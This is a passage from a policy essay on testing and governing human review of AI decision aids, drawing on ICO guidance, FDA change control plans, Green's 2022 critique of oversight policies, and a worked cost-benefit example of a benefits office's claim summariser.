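In *Human review*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) lists the kind of criteria it uses to judge whether an organisation's human review is meaningful. The ICO expects organisations to document a test plan with a sampling method, a sample size, and "target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerance", and to report the results to senior managers. Organisations should also log each override with the reason, and give reviewers manageable caseloads, training and enough independence to challenge decisions.

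However, the targets apply to the AI's output. Reviewers test the system, but the expected checks don't include a target for the reviewers' catch rate. The closest check is a "mystery shopping" exercise, in which someone gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The ICO lists this as an option rather than an expectation.

Another option is a planned fallback. If reviewers find a serious fault in the AI that makes the decisions, the organisation works wholly or partly by hand for an agreed period while developers fix it. To plan the same for a checking aid, the office would also need to know how well caseworkers perform without it.

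### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device with software that keeps changing can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, what result each must achieve, and the benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Congress wrote this into law in 2022.

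For example, a company whose software marks suspicious areas on mammograms might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The company could commit to releasing the update under that plan only if the software still marks at least 90% of known cancers, with no more false marks than before. The EU's definition of a substantial modification similarly excludes changes that the provider planned for in its original assessment.

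The benefits office could write such a plan for access changes. The plan would list likely changes, such as updating the summariser or extending it to disability claims, and set a test and a limit for each. It could allow an update only if a non-inferiority test shows that caseworkers' catch rate doesn't fall by more than a fixed margin. It should also say who can restore the old version and how quickly. Setting the limit beforehand would make it harder for managers to explain away a bad result once they have paid for the tool.

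The main difficulty is that the effect of an access change depends on the staff, whereas a device maker can test software on stored images overnight. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50% takes about 380 planted errors with each version, by the sample-size formula in the section on police reports. If the office planted an error in one of every 20 claims, it would have 500 a year, enough to test about one update, but vendors may update their models every few months.

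A workable plan would reserve tests with caseworkers for larger changes. For smaller updates, the office could run the new summariser on past claims with known errors and count how many of those errors its summaries reveal. That measures c, the share of errors on which the aid is right, without taking up caseworkers' time. If c fell below the break-even point, here about 67%, the office would reject the update. This shortcut assumes that caseworkers would respond to the new summaries as they did to the old ones, so the office would still need to test caseworkers occasionally.

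The FDA reviews a device maker's plan, but no regulator reviews or approves a plan when an office adds a summariser. A plan also would not have prevented the sudden loss of Claude at HHS, though with one HHS could have had a tested replacement ready.

### Green's proposal

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that most of these policies have the wrong starting point. Green surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend such oversight: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about two disputed risk-assessment tools. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that involve facial recognition.

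Green objects that these policies assume people can check an algorithm's output. He reviewed the research on how people work with algorithms and concludes that the vast majority of it suggests they can't do so reliably. The rules may then make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

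He would therefore require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it for high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all, that the proposed oversight works, and that the algorithm improves human decisions. If the evidence is insufficient, the agency should not use the algorithm. The agency would also have to publish its justification, and the public would have to review and approve it before the agency could start using the algorithm.

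Later studies, such as those of doctors approving drafted replies and radiologists given wrong suggestions, mostly support his diagnosis. But even if people can't reliably oversee AI, their checks can still help. The DeepMind fact-checkers did better than the AI on the difficult sentences, and the law students caught most of the defects in the court files. How well people check depends on the task and on what they see, which is a good reason to require a test in each workplace.

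Green's rule would apply to the benefits office's summariser if the summariser counts as an algorithm in the decision process. The office would then have to show that caseworkers do better with the tool. It wouldn't have to show anything to leave caseworkers working as they do now, or to withdraw the tool five years after introducing it.

### The case against making the tool prove itself

Withholding a useful tool harms people, even though nobody can identify them. If the summariser is the good version, each year of waiting for approval leaves 32 wrong decisions in place that caseworkers would otherwise have caught. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists caught a larger share of cancers with AI than without it. A programme that requires its own trial before adopting the software will miss some cancers in the meantime that the software would have helped to find. Officials rarely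 have to answer for delaying a good tool, though they may face a hearing for approving a bad one.

Unaided work has also never had to meet the standard that Green sets for algorithms. The Los Angeles court granted some default judgments that it should have refused, and nobody had asked it to prove that its attorneys catch defects. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. Testing only algorithms means accepting the errors in unaided work because people are used to them.

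Proof can also be impossible to get before access. The best evidence about a tool comes from using it, and the tool may have changed by the time a public body has approved the study. A small office can't collect hundreds of planted errors for each version. If small offices can't use a tool without that evidence, only large organisations will have checking aids, and small ones will keep missing errors the aids could find.

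These are strong arguments against banning untested tools, but they don't support adopting tools without measuring their effects. American radiologists had widely adopted computer-aided detection before large comparisons found no benefit. The claim that withholding a tool leads to deaths also assumes that the tool helps, which is the point in dispute. Unlike aided work, unaided work becomes harder to measure once an organisation has abandoned it, as METR found in its second trial.

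It would be fairer to place the burden of proof on a change in how a tool is used than on the tool itself. For an office that has used an AI summariser for years, returning to unaided work is an untested change. An organisation that grants a checking aid, withdraws one, or refuses to try one that worked elsewhere should measure what its staff catch with and without it.

### Harm and reversibility

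Duties under the AI Act depend on whether a system is high-risk, and oversight must be in proportion to the risks. This roughly amounts to demanding more proof when errors do more harm, which seems natural. However, when errors do more harm, withholding a good tool does more damage, as does providing a bad one. For example, either mistake with a summariser is worse if a wrong refusal means eviction rather than a late payment.

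In the benefits office, for example, a year's use of the summariser would lead to 32 more errors caught if it is the good version and 40 fewer if it is the bad one. If those are the only possibilities, the office should grant it when the chance that it is good exceeds 40 ÷ (32 + 40), or about 56%. If each error were ten times as harmful, both the gain and the loss would be ten times as large, so the threshold would stay the same.

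Greater harm justifies spending more on evidence. If the tool is equally likely to be good or bad, the office would do best not to grant it. If the office could learn beforehand which version it had, it would catch 16 more errors a year on average, because half the time it would find that the tool is good and grant it. An expensive trial is probably justified if each of those errors would lead to an eviction, but it may not be if each would only make a payment late.

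The threshold depends on how easily the office can reverse its decision. Suppose a year with the bad summariser leaves caseworkers out of practice, so that they catch 40 fewer errors in the following year too. Wrongly granting the tool would then lead them to miss 80 more errors in total, and the office should be about 71% sure the tool is good before starting. If the office could discover the problem and switch the tool off after three months, with no loss of skill, caseworkers would miss about 10 more errors. The office could then try the tool with only a 24% chance that it is good, since a good version would stay in use and help caseworkers catch the full 32 extra errors.

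An organisation can make a change more reversible. The benefits office could give the summariser to half of its caseworkers, chosen at random, and compare their results with the others'. This would halve the damage from a bad version and keep the other caseworkers in practice at working without the tool, but it would also halve the gain from a good version during the test. The office should keep the original files so that it can find wrongful refusals later and repay the claimants. A screening programme can't undo a missed cancer in this way, so it has more reason to test readers on old mammograms before they use a new tool on patients.

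Emergencies call for acting before the evidence is complete. The Michigan hospital paused its sepsis alerts on limited evidence because nurses couldn't keep up with them. A hospital can reverse a pause within days, so requiring a full trial first would have made little sense. The longer a pause lasts, the more staff and routines adapt to it, which makes it harder to reverse and weakens the case for not measuring its effects.
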